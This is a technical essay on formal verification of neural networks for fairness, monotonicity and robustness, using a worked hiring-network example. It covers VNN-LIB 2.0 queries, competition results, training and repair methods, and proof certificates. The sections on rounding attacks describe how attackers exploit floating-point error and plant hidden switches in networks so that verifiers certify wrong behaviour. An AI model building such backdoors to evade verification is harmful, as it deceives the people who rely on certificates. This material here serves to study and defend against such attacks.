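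VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the need to merge, because a query can now declare several networks and state how they are related. `equal-to` means two networks use the same model file, which suits fairness, monotonicity and global robustness. `isomorphic-to` means they have the same structure but may have different weights, which suits a comparison before and after retraining. Daggitt announced the release of VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list, and a paper on its formal foundations followed in May 2026.

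If the solver has proved that a hidden unit is off for every applicant in a region, it can reuse that proof for a second network that is identical to the first and takes inputs from the same region.

After a line that gives the format's version, the fairness query for the hiring network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network f2
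  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  X2 real [3])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

; limits on interview score and experience
(assert (and (>= X[0] 1.0) (<= X[0] 5.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= X[2] 5.0)))

; same interview score and experience
(assert (== X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (== X[2] X2[2]))

; a woman and a man
(assert (== X[1] 0.0))
(assert (== X2[1] 1.0))

; different decisions
(assert (or (and (> Y[0] 0.0) (<= Y2[0] 0.0))
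            (and (<= Y[0] 0.0) (> Y2[0] 0.0))))
```

Positions in the format start from 0, so `X[1]` is gender. The query contains no equations for the hidden units because the solver reads those from the model file. The query fixes the first applicant as a woman and the second as a man. This misses no counterexamples, because the last condition covers a change of decision in either direction. The other two attributes may take fractional values here, so the developer would have to check that a counterexample describes a possible person.

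To check monotonicity in experience, the developer would

- replace the equality on experience with `(<= X[2] X2[2])` and add an upper limit for `X2[2]`
- require equal genders, each either 0 or 1
- keep only the first half of the last condition.

To check whether two networks are equivalent, the developer would replace `equal-to` with `isomorphic-to`, make all three inputs equal and supply a second model file. The query can omit `isomorphic-to` if the networks have different structures, as a large network and a smaller imitation of it usually do.

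The format does not allow a network declared equal to another to serve as the reference for a third. A rule about three runs of the same network can still be written by declaring both the second and third copies equal to the first.

### The relational benchmarks in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included two relational benchmarks that were available only in the new format, each with 50 problems based on the ACAS Xu networks. Both belonged to the extended track, which scores benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main one. The time limits averaged about 100 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

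| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: violated | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

The isomorphic results are more informative because they include proofs. Two ACAS Xu networks together have nearly as many units as two copies of BM4, the largest of Fairify's networks, and α-β-CROWN settled all 50 problems at this size. But ACAS Xu has far fewer inputs than BM4, and two networks that receive the same input add no unknowns beyond that input. Ladner and colleagues' report does not yet describe either benchmark, so it is unclear how large the input regions are and how closely the two networks must agree.

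PyRAT's developers say it can support such rules because it uses relational zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, for example 2 + 3e in one copy and 2.1 + 3e in the other, with e between −1 and 1. Each value can vary by 6, but their difference is always 0.1 because the 3e terms cancel. This gives PyRAT much of the benefit of difference variables without a separate variable for every unit.

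Every rule in the monotonic benchmark was false, which is unsurprising because nothing obvious forces a collision-avoidance network's scores to rise or fall steadily with its inputs. The benchmark therefore shows only that current tools find violations easily. NN4Sys, the benchmark that includes the database indexes, provides better evidence that tools can prove monotonicity. Some of its rules require a larger output for a larger input, for instance when a network estimates how many records a database query will return. α-β-CROWN proved these along with the rest of the benchmark.

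## Training or repairing a model so that the proof succeeds

In its main experiment, Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 networks, left six undecided and proved none fair. No solver can prove that a network follows a rule it breaks, so a lender who wants a proof for a network with violations has to change the network. Training with a penalty for breaking the rule makes violations rarer but doesn't prove that there are none. Another option is to build the network so that it cannot break the rule, whatever weights training produces. The lender can also repair a trained network using a list of inputs, but this usually gives a proof only for those inputs and others close to them.

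### A penalty for breaking the rule

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to the loss for rules of the form "P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P sets fixed limits on the inputs. For each training example, an attack searches the region P allows for the input that violates Q most, and training then reduces both terms together.

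To measure how badly an output breaks Q, they use a differentiable logic, which translates a logical formula into a number that training can reduce step by step. One such logic, DL2, translates a ≤ b into max(0, a − b), which is zero if the condition holds. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of penalties is zero only if each penalty is zero, and "or" becomes multiplication. Apart from scores of exactly zero, the rule that two applicants get the same decision becomes

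max(0, y)·max(0, −y′) + max(0, −y)·max(0, y′).

In the hiring network, the violating pair with scores of 0.12 and −0.48 gets a penalty of 0.12 × 0.48 = 0.0576. Any pair whose two inputs get the same decision has a penalty of zero.

Flinkow and colleagues swap DL2's definitions of "and" and "or" in their paper. An output can't violate both bounds of the condition 0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19 at once, so multiplying the two penalties, as the printed "and" does, would always give zero and the network would learn nothing from the condition. Their software evidently adds the penalties, because training on this condition worked. Their ACAS Xu example also mistakenly turns an upper limit of 60 feet per second on the other aircraft's speed into a lower limit. A developer who copied it would train the network on fast aircraft instead of slow ones.

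The choice of logic also affects training. In Gödel logic, an "and" is only as true as its less true half, so improving only the other half doesn't change the result. In DL2, improving either half improves the result, but writing the same condition twice doubles its weight. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no "and" can reward progress on every part while being unaffected by both repetition and regrouping of the parts.

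Flinkow and colleagues tested the method on a controller for a gliding drone, a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The condition above applies when the drone is close to its intended path and at a suitable angle. After ordinary training, an attack broke the rule in every test case. After training with DL2, the rule held under attack in 95 per cent of cases, but the controller's typical error rose from 3 to 9 per cent of its output range. All the reported percentages for the drone are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably covered only 64 cases. To get a proof, the developer still has to run a verifier on the finished network.

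### Penalising the bound instead of the violation

Certified training replaces the attack, which can miss the worst input in a region, with bound propagation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the basic loss as

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the bound),

where κ falls from 1 towards 0 during training.

Suppose the employer requires the hiring network to accept everyone with an interview score of 4 or 5. The network's lowest output for this group is 1.0, above the acceptance threshold of zero, so training against attacks would have no violations to penalise. But the lower bound from interval arithmetic is −0.3, and certified training would adjust the weights until that bound rose above zero. This makes the later proof easy but restricts a network that already satisfied the rule.

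*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that tighter bounds consistently give worse results, contrary to what one might expect, and cites the explanation that they make the loss less smooth and harder to reduce. The leading methods therefore combine simple intervals with attacks. The combined loss is no longer a safe upper limit, so the guarantee comes from running a verifier after training.

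Penalties can also be hard to balance. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), a study of text classifiers, penalised the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The resulting classifiers either gave nearly every text the same label, with 55.7 per cent accuracy on one dataset, or had almost no verified accuracy. The alternative was to design the classifier so that the constant is fixed at 1.

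### Networks that cannot break the rule

The simplest way to guarantee individual fairness is to leave the protected attribute out of the network's inputs. This loses nothing in principle, because any network that satisfies Definition 1 over the whole domain makes decisions that depend only on the other attributes. Leaving the attribute out does not guarantee ε-fairness, which also restricts how decisions may depend on the other attributes. Some single-run rules are just as simple to guarantee. For example, a developer can add a line of code that overrides the network so that the lender never refuses an applicant with no debt and an income above $200,000.

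Monotonicity takes more work. A ReLU network is guaranteed to be monotone in an attribute if the product of the weights along every path from that input to the score is at least zero. The hiring network passes this test for the interview score, where the two products are 2 × 0.2 and −0.2 × −1. It fails the test for experience because the product along the path through the second hidden unit is 0.4 × −1.

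A developer could guarantee monotonicity by allowing only non-negative weights, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains why this is too restrictive. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, because ReLU bends only upwards. If the second year of experience adds 0.3 to the score, every later year must add at least 0.3, so the network cannot learn that experience matters less after ten years.

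Surprisingly, four layers of non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function. The sign reversals cancel in pairs, so the score still rises with the inputs, but every other layer now bends the opposite way. Sartor and colleagues' final design avoids restricting the weights at all. Each layer computes

W⁺·ReLU(x) + W⁻·ReLU(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, ReLU(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns the fall into a rise. The network is therefore monotone for every input, and no solver is needed to prove it.

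On a loan-default dataset where 5 of the 28 attributes must have a monotone effect, this design was 65.4 per cent accurate. An earlier method that trains with a penalty and then checks the network by mixed-integer programming reached 65.2 per cent. Every method in the comparison guarantees monotonicity, so these figures do not show how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing it.

Monotonicity also makes other rules easier to prove. Over a box of inputs, a function that rises with every input is lowest at one corner and highest at the opposite one, so two runs of the network give its exact range, however many inputs there are. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this idea to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. Its certificates are neural networks with monotonicity built in, which makes it possible to check the boundaries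 of a limited number of cells instead of searching the whole state space. The paper certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, while the safety certificates in the 2026 competition had at most six. The system itself must also be monotone, like a road network where more cars now never mean fewer cars later.

### Starting from a fair network

Zhang and Sun keep the protected attribute as an input and try to preserve fairness throughout training. They start with untrained networks that Fairify proved fair in less than 40 minutes each. These networks have random weights close to zero and five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units. On AC7, a trained network with the same number of hidden units, Fairify ran for 178 minutes on 21 of the 16,000 regions and proved none of them fair.

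Training then randomises the protected attribute. Each time the program uses a record, it keeps the true value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. With two values and γ = 0, p is ½, so the recorded gender becomes a coin toss and the network can learn nothing from it. Zhang and Sun choose γ by solving equations that make the average update zero for certain units.

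| Dataset (protected attribute) | Time to prove the starting network fair | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (race) | 38.1 min | 83.30% | 83.24% |
| Bank (age) | 4.2 min | 89.00% | 88.51% |
| Credit (gender) | 2.3 min | 75.50% | 75.00% |
| Compas (race) | 12.0 min | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Health (gender) | 14.9 min | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Law school (gender) | 14.5 min | 84.41% | 84.40% |

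With the modified training, changing the protected attribute never changed a decision on the test data. With ordinary training, changing gender altered 74 per cent of the decisions on the law-school data. The modified training took 122 seconds on the census data, 2 per cent longer than ordinary training.

Zhang and Sun ran Fairify only on the starting networks, so none of the trained networks has been proved fair. They conclude that the trained networks need no further verification, but their argument does not establish this. Their theorem shows only that an updated network "is expected to be individually fair", which means fair on average over random draws. Any actual update can deviate from that average, and training involves thousands of updates. The proof also assumes that two otherwise identical applicants start with identical scores, whereas Fairify proves only that they get identical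 decisions. Scores of 0.001 and 0.002, for example, pass Fairify's check but violate the assumption.

A developer could close this gap by setting every weight from the protected input to zero after training. The network would then certainly be fair, and if it had learned to ignore the attribute, its accuracy should hardly change. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with a network trained without the attribute, so it is unclear what the randomisation adds.

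### Repairing the last layer

ProF, the tool presented in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repairs networks that are already trained. It starts from 100 randomly chosen training records and considers, for each one, everyone who counts as similar under the fairness rule. The repair has two steps:

1. ProF computes bounds on the last hidden layer's outputs for each group of similar people, and retrains the earlier layers for 200 rounds to narrow these bounds. It limits the damage to accuracy by including the ordinary loss on up to 500 training records.
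2. An optimiser finds the smallest change to the last layer's weights and constant that puts all the scores in each group on the same side of zero.

The optimiser uses one yes-or-no variable per record to choose the side, so their number does not grow with the network. The formula is also hard to solve because it multiplies two unknowns, the change in a weight and the output of the unit it applies to. ProF avoids this multiplication by replacing the search for the worst output with its dual problem.

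Used alone on the hiring network, the second step produces equal treatment by refusing both applicants. With an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the woman scores 0.12 and is accepted, while the man scores −0.48 and is refused. Accepting both would require raising the weight on h₁ from 0.2 to about 0.279, but refusing both only requires lowering it to just under 0.179. The optimiser makes the smaller change, so the woman loses the job, because this step doesn't take into account which decision was correct.

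The new weight also causes a violation elsewhere. The network used to accept both applicants when they had an interview score of 2 and three years of experience, but it now rejects the man. It had six violating pairs before the repair and still has six.

The retraining in the first step helps the repair generalise. ProF's developers tested it on networks from Fairify and FairQuant, with nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Repairs took 18 seconds on average.

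| Average over nine settings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair among the 100 repaired records | 9.22% | 0% |
| Unfair in the full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| Unfair among 100,000 random profiles | 4.79% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy | 79.13% | 76.86% |

Only the result for the 100 repaired records is proved. Sampling still found violations in five of the nine settings, so the correct answer for the whole input space would be SAT. The proof adds little under Definition 1, as with FairNNV's checks of recorded individuals. It is more useful for relaxed rules, such as one that treats people as similar if their weekly hours differ by at most one. Under such rules, ProF again removed every violation from the repaired records, and the unfair share of the full dataset fell from 6.68 to 0.52 per cent.

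A developer who wants a proof for the whole input space could run Fairify on the repaired network, add any counterexamples to the repair set and repeat until Fairify returns UNSAT for every region. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes existing repair methods that use such a loop for rules over continuous regions. The loop may never finish, because each repair can create new violations, as happened in the hiring network.

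ProF's second step suits many rules other than fairness. If a rule specifies which side of a limit the score must be on, the optimiser doesn't have to choose a side, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. ProF's developers say the first step is specific to fairness because it makes the outputs for similar people more alike without considering the correct label. A robustness repair would also have to make the shared label correct.

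### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

A common objection is that a model trained to be easy to verify will be less accurate. The measured losses range from almost nothing to 13 percentage points:

| Method | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with DL2 | Handwritten digits, robustness | 99.30% | 96.96% |
| Penalty with fuzzy logic | Handwritten digits, robustness | 99.30% | 86.27% |
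| Zhang and Sun | Nine fairness settings | 80.84% | 80.17% |
| ProF | Nine fairness settings | 79.13% | 76.86% |

With either of the two penalties for handwritten digits, the network resisted attack on about 92 per cent of test images, but one penalty reduced accuracy more than five times as much as the other. A large loss of accuracy may therefore be due to the training method rather than the rule.

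Some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. If age helps to predict repayment, a network that ignores age will be less accurate, however easy it is to verify. But the Compas results suggest that this explains only part of the loss. Zhang and Sun's method reduced accuracy by 4.8 points when it protected race. ProF reduced it by only 1.4 points, and afterwards changing race altered none of the decisions in the full dataset. The two studies used different networks and test data, so the comparison is rough. Small differences on the credit data are even less informative, because Zhang and Sun tested on 200 people and a single applicant changes accuracy by half a point.

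Kaulen and colleagues found that poor tuning explains part of the drop in accuracy reported for certified training. Earlier studies usually published one combination of ordinary and certified accuracy for each method. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best combinations, and for most methods they found settings that beat the published results on both measures. No method was best throughout. SABR, which computes bounds for only a small part of each region, generally did better when ordinary accuracy mattered most, while MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss from an attack with the loss at the bound, gave stronger guarantees.

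## What a proof guarantees about the deployed model

Suppose Fairify checks the lender's network and returns UNSAT for every region without using heuristic pruning, so the proof applies to the original network. The lender now knows that one formula has no solution. But the deployed program rounds its arithmetic, the verifier may have a bug, and some applicants may fall outside the formula's input limits. The rule being verified may also allow the kind of discrimination the lender wanted to prevent.

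### Exact and rounded arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, the hiring network gives a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience a score of 0, so it refuses him. A computer stores weights such as 0.2 and 0.7 as nearby binary fractions and rounds the result of each step, so the decision depends on how the program calculates:

| Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0 | Refuse |
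| 64-bit numbers | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Accept |
| 32-bit numbers | 0 | Refuse |
| 32-bit numbers, rounding the last multiplication and subtraction in one step | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Accept |

Z3 calculates with exact fractions, so it returns UNSAT when a developer asks whether the network ever accepts this man, yet the 64-bit program accepts him. Copying the stored binary weights into the formula doesn't solve the problem. With the 32-bit weights, the exact score is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the network in the formula accepts him, but the ordinary 32-bit program rejects him.

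Rounding matters only when the network's score is very close to the boundary. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the network's score is always at least 1.0, so a rounding error of this size can't change a decision. For a single-run rule, the developer can therefore add a safety margin, for example by requiring scores above 0.001 instead of 0. A margin works less well for fairness, because two applicants who both score 0.0005 then count as a possible violation, and if incomes can take any value, almost every useful network gives some applicants such scores.

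### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find these borderline cases on purpose. They took images for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had proved robustness, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image that the running program classified differently. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the same network and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest GPU implementation, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

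CROWN, the bound-propagation method, did not certify any of the darkened digit images. Its bounds are looser than MIPVerify's exact calculation, and this looseness happened to provide a safety margin. Jia and Rinard still made CROWN give a wrong result by designing a network for that purpose.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch inside a network. One version of the switch adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it, which gives 512 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the program starts with 2⁵³ instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. The network behaves normally when the sum is 512 and gives wrong classes when it is 0. A verifier that adds the numbers in the usual order gets 512, and its analysis doesn't cover the other result even if it rounds its bounds outwards for safety.

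None of the computing environments in the study triggered this version, but several triggered simpler ones. One digit classifier classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a GPU processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same GPU processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers Szász and colleagues tested missed at least two of the five switches. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would then model the exact network more accurately, not the deployed one.

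A hidden switch is mainly a concern for lenders who buy a network with a certificate rather than train their own, but ordinary variation in outputs affects both kinds of lender. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking that someone ran a network correctly, lists the order of additions, merged GPU operations and scheduling as causes of this variation. A lender may score one application on its own during the day and an identical one in a large batch overnight. If the score is close enough to the decision boundary, the two can get different decisions, even if the network never receives the applicant's race.

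Szász and colleagues believe that a sound check of a deployed network will need strong assumptions about the environment. If the hardware and software always perform the same operations in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order and apply the same rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, the program can round away any error, so the verifier and the deployed network compute the same values. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for robustness certificates.

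The specification should also state which arithmetic it uses. The fairness query for the hiring network declares its inputs and outputs as `real`, but VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows types such as 64-bit floating-point numbers. However, Daggitt and his coauthors point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not formally define what a network file computes.

### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

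Rounding also makes it harder to judge a SAT answer. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the limits changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original specification while another got credit for a counterexample to the relaxed one.

In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compared the output with the rule:

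- If the output broke the rule exactly, the counterexample earned full points, and any tool that had answered UNSAT was wrong.
- If the output broke the rule only after allowing a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points but did not count against an UNSAT answer.
- Any other counterexample was incorrect and cost the tool 150 points, fifteen times the reward for a correct answer.

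The man who scores 0 could fall into the middle group. A tool might report him as a counterexample to "the network never accepts this man", and the reference run might give exactly 0. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the implementation. A fixed reference only makes the competition's results reproducible. A lender should instead run counterexamples on its own production software, because that software produces the decisions applicants receive.

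### Bugs in the verifier

An UNSAT answer is harder to check than a counterexample, which you can confirm by running the network. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, and the organisers learned only later that Marabou's results were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors by planting known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the planted inputs that strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts, failed to find. This left 206 problems for which UNSAT is certainly wrong.

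α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their average. Both tools use the same library for computing bounds, and it wrongly assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for three other networks, and the cause is still unknown. The shared bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they use the same code.

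All the SoundnessBench problems in the 2025 competition were SAT, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so a tool could have avoided mistakes by never answering UNSAT. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and several tools proved 14 of them:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
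| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. These totals don't separate the two, so some or all of NeuralSAT's eight penalties may be for invalid counterexamples. A clean result is limited evidence, because a benchmark can reveal only the bugs that its networks trigger. The average-pooling bug would have gone unnoticed if every network in the benchmark had used patches that fit together exactly.

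### Proof certificates

The lender can have the verifier produce a certificate and check it with a much simpler program, rather than trusting the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this feature to Marabou. The certificate is a tree of the verifier's case splits, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers used to prove that its case is impossible.

For example, take the rule that the hiring network accepts everyone with an interview score of 5. The first hidden unit is always on here, so the tree needs only two leaves, one for each state of the second unit. If the second unit is on, the equations are

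- h₁ − 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.2x₃ = 0
- h₂ + 0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.4x₃ = 0
- y − 0.2h₁ + h₂ = 0

The certificate supplies the multipliers 0.2, −1 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results, which gives

y − 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.16x₃ = 0.

A violation requires y ≤ 0. With x₁ = 5, x₂ at most 1 and x₃ at most 5, the left side is at most −3 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −1.6. It cannot equal 0, so this case contains no violation. The same multipliers rule out a violation in the other leaf, where the second equation is h₂ = 0 and the left side is at most −2.

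*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) gives the general condition. If the equations are A·x = 0, a list of multipliers w proves UNSAT when wᵀ·A·x is below 0 for every x within the limits. Checking w takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding it took a long search.

If rounding led the verifier to a wrong UNSAT answer, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. The answer may still be correct when a check fails, because the mistake may be only in the certificate. The user can then use another solver to prove that leaf and insert its proof into the tree. Certificates can be very large, since a search with a million cases needs a tree of similar size. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to make them smaller.

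The lender still has to trust the checker. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker, written in a language that supports mathematical proofs about programs, and proves that the checker's core is sound.

A formally verified checker can still report the wrong result. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote and formally verified checkers for general SAT and SMT proofs. In one test, a checker with two exit commands swapped still passed formal verification, although it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The formal proof evidently did not cover the message shown to the user.

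The 2026 competition did not require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. A certificate also proves only that the formula has no solution. Fairify's output condition mistakenly misses violations where one score is exactly 0, and a certificate would not reveal this mistake because the incorrect formula really is unsatisfiable in some regions.

### Applicants outside the limits

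Biswas and Rajan take the limits from the training data, so a proof doesn't cover an applicant whose income is higher than any in that data. The lender can add a few lines of code that send such applications to a human. As inflation raises incomes, more applicants will exceed the limit. The lender can then raise it and verify only the added range, because the existing proofs still hold as long as the network hasn't changed.

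Separate limits on each attribute also allow people who cannot exist, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate and 40 years of work experience. A proof that covers these people still holds for real applicants, but including them can prevent a proof because the solver may return SAT for a pair who could never apply.

Excluding impossible people can make the rule too weak. The census data include sex and a "relationship" attribute, whose values include husband and wife, so a fairness check on sex compares a male husband with a female husband. If the developer rules this out by requiring every husband to be male and every wife to be female, the check no longer covers husbands or wives, because Definition 1 changes a person's sex but keeps "husband" or "wife" fixed. A network that approved every husband and refused every wife could then get UNSAT.

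### Discrimination that the rule allows

That network could discriminate by sex without using the sex attribute. Similarly, if a lender deletes race from its data but keeps ZIP code, its model could still discriminate by race. Definition 1 cannot detect this because it compares only applicants with the same ZIP code.

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a different objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), that ignoring a protected attribute can harm the people it was meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. That score satisfies Definition 1, but using sex to correct the error could violate it. They argue that it is often better to treat people alike when the most accurate estimates available give them similar risk. A verifier can't check this from the network alone, because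 the accuracy of the estimates depends on how people behave.

ε-fairness partly solves the ZIP code problem. A developer can keep race in the formula without connecting it to the network, and let the two applicants have different ZIP codes. If the network approves one and refuses the other because of where they live, the solver returns SAT. But with unlimited tolerance on ZIP code, the network passes only if ZIP code never affects a decision, so the developer could simply delete that input too. Many legitimate attributes, such as income, are also correlated with race, and removing all of them would leave the lender with little information about who can repay.

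Causal definitions try to separate legitimate influences from unfair ones. Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different, including any effect this would have had on their other attributes. In simple cases, Fairify's formula can express this by replacing an equality. Suppose the employer believes that interviewers give women one point less than equally good men. The formula should then compare a woman who scored x₁ with a man who scored x₁ + 1. For the hiring network, the result depends entirely on this belief:

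| Assumed bias of interviewers | Interview score of the man in each pair | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | 6 of 30 |
| One point against women | x₁ + 1 | 0 of 24 |
| One point in favour of women | x₁ − 1 | 8 of 24 |

The six violations under Definition 1 all favour women. If interviewers mark women down by a point, the network compensates for this and the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. Each answer is correct under its own assumption, but the employer needs evidence about the interviews to know which assumption is true.

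### Robustness to the wrong label

Local robustness, as both Szász and colleagues and Jia and Rinard use it, has a similar gap because it doesn't require the original label to be correct. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is still robust around that image if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. A classifier that gives all images the same label is robust everywhere.

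Zhou and colleagues instead require every nearby input to get the correct label, which excludes both classifiers if the labels in the data are right. A verifier can't check those labels. SoundnessBench uses random inputs with randomly assigned labels, and verifiers still prove robustness for some of them. Even with correct labels, the proof covers only small changes to each pixel, so it doesn't apply to a stop sign that is tilted or half covered in snow.

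## Rules that do not fit the form

A solver can refute every rule discussed so far with one input or one pair of inputs. Unequal approval rates, however, are a property of a whole population, so no single pair of applicants can prove them. A rule that every refused applicant can do something to win approval is broken only if some applicant would still be refused after trying every available option. A controller may crash a car only after dozens of decisions that each look reasonable. Nobody has a formula that defines a deceptive answer. Each of these problems needs a different method, and for deception, no method yet covers the rule people care about.

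### Proportions in a population

Group fairness compares a model's approval rates for different groups. One common version, the 80 per cent rule from hiring law, requires the less favoured group's approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other group's.

Whether the hiring network passes depends on who applies, so a verifier needs a population model, which gives the probability of each kind of applicant. If all 60 profiles in the network's domain are equally common, the network accepts 28 of the 30 women and 22 of the 30 men. The men's rate is 79 per cent of the women's, so the network narrowly fails. If nobody with an interview score of 1 applies, it accepts all 24 women and 22 of the 24 men. The men's rate is then 92 per cent of the women's, so the network passes. It still violates individual fairness in this smaller population, because two of the six violating pairs have an interview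 score of 2.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, which takes a decision program and a population model and computes bounds on the ratio of the two rates. In the paper's example, a program hires people on the basis of college rank and experience. It does not use ethnicity, so it satisfies Definition 1 automatically. In the population model, members of a minority tend to come from lower-ranked colleges, and FairSquare proved that their hiring rate is less than 90 per cent of everyone else's. The rates calculated from the model's distributions are about 9 per cent for the minority and 19 per cent for everyone else.

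Albarghouthi and colleagues then multiplied the weight on experience by five, and FairSquare proved that the new program passes. The new rates are about 82 and 87 per cent. They left the cut-off unchanged, so the program now hires almost everyone, which accounts for much of the improvement.

FairSquare also uses an SMT solver, but to measure a set of people instead of searching for a single person. The formula describes everyone the program hires, and the solver repeatedly finds boxes that lie entirely inside that set. The probability of a box is easy to calculate when the attributes vary independently, and the total probability of non-overlapping boxes is a lower limit on the hiring rate. Subtracting the total for boxes of people the program refuses from 1 gives an upper limit.

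*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) replaces the solver with the bound propagation and splitting that ordinary network verifiers use. On the hiring network, such a tool could quickly prove that everyone with an interview score of at least 3 is accepted, which puts both rates between 60 and 100 per cent. Further splits would narrow the range. Because 79 per cent is so close to the 80 per cent limit, the tool could not settle the question until it classified all 28 accepted women and all 8 refused men.

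The same approach works for rules unrelated to fairness. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a quantitative property by an input region, a set of wanted outputs and a share p. The property holds if at least a share p of the region produces wanted outputs. A developer could reuse Fairify's regions here, but would have to weight each one by its probability.

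### Sampling with a known chance of error

Exact methods have had trouble with large models. The largest network in FairSquare's benchmark has 37 parameters. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VeriFair, a tool that is faster but not certain to be right. VeriFair draws random people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and stops when it has enough evidence. It checked a network of about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ of giving the wrong answer.

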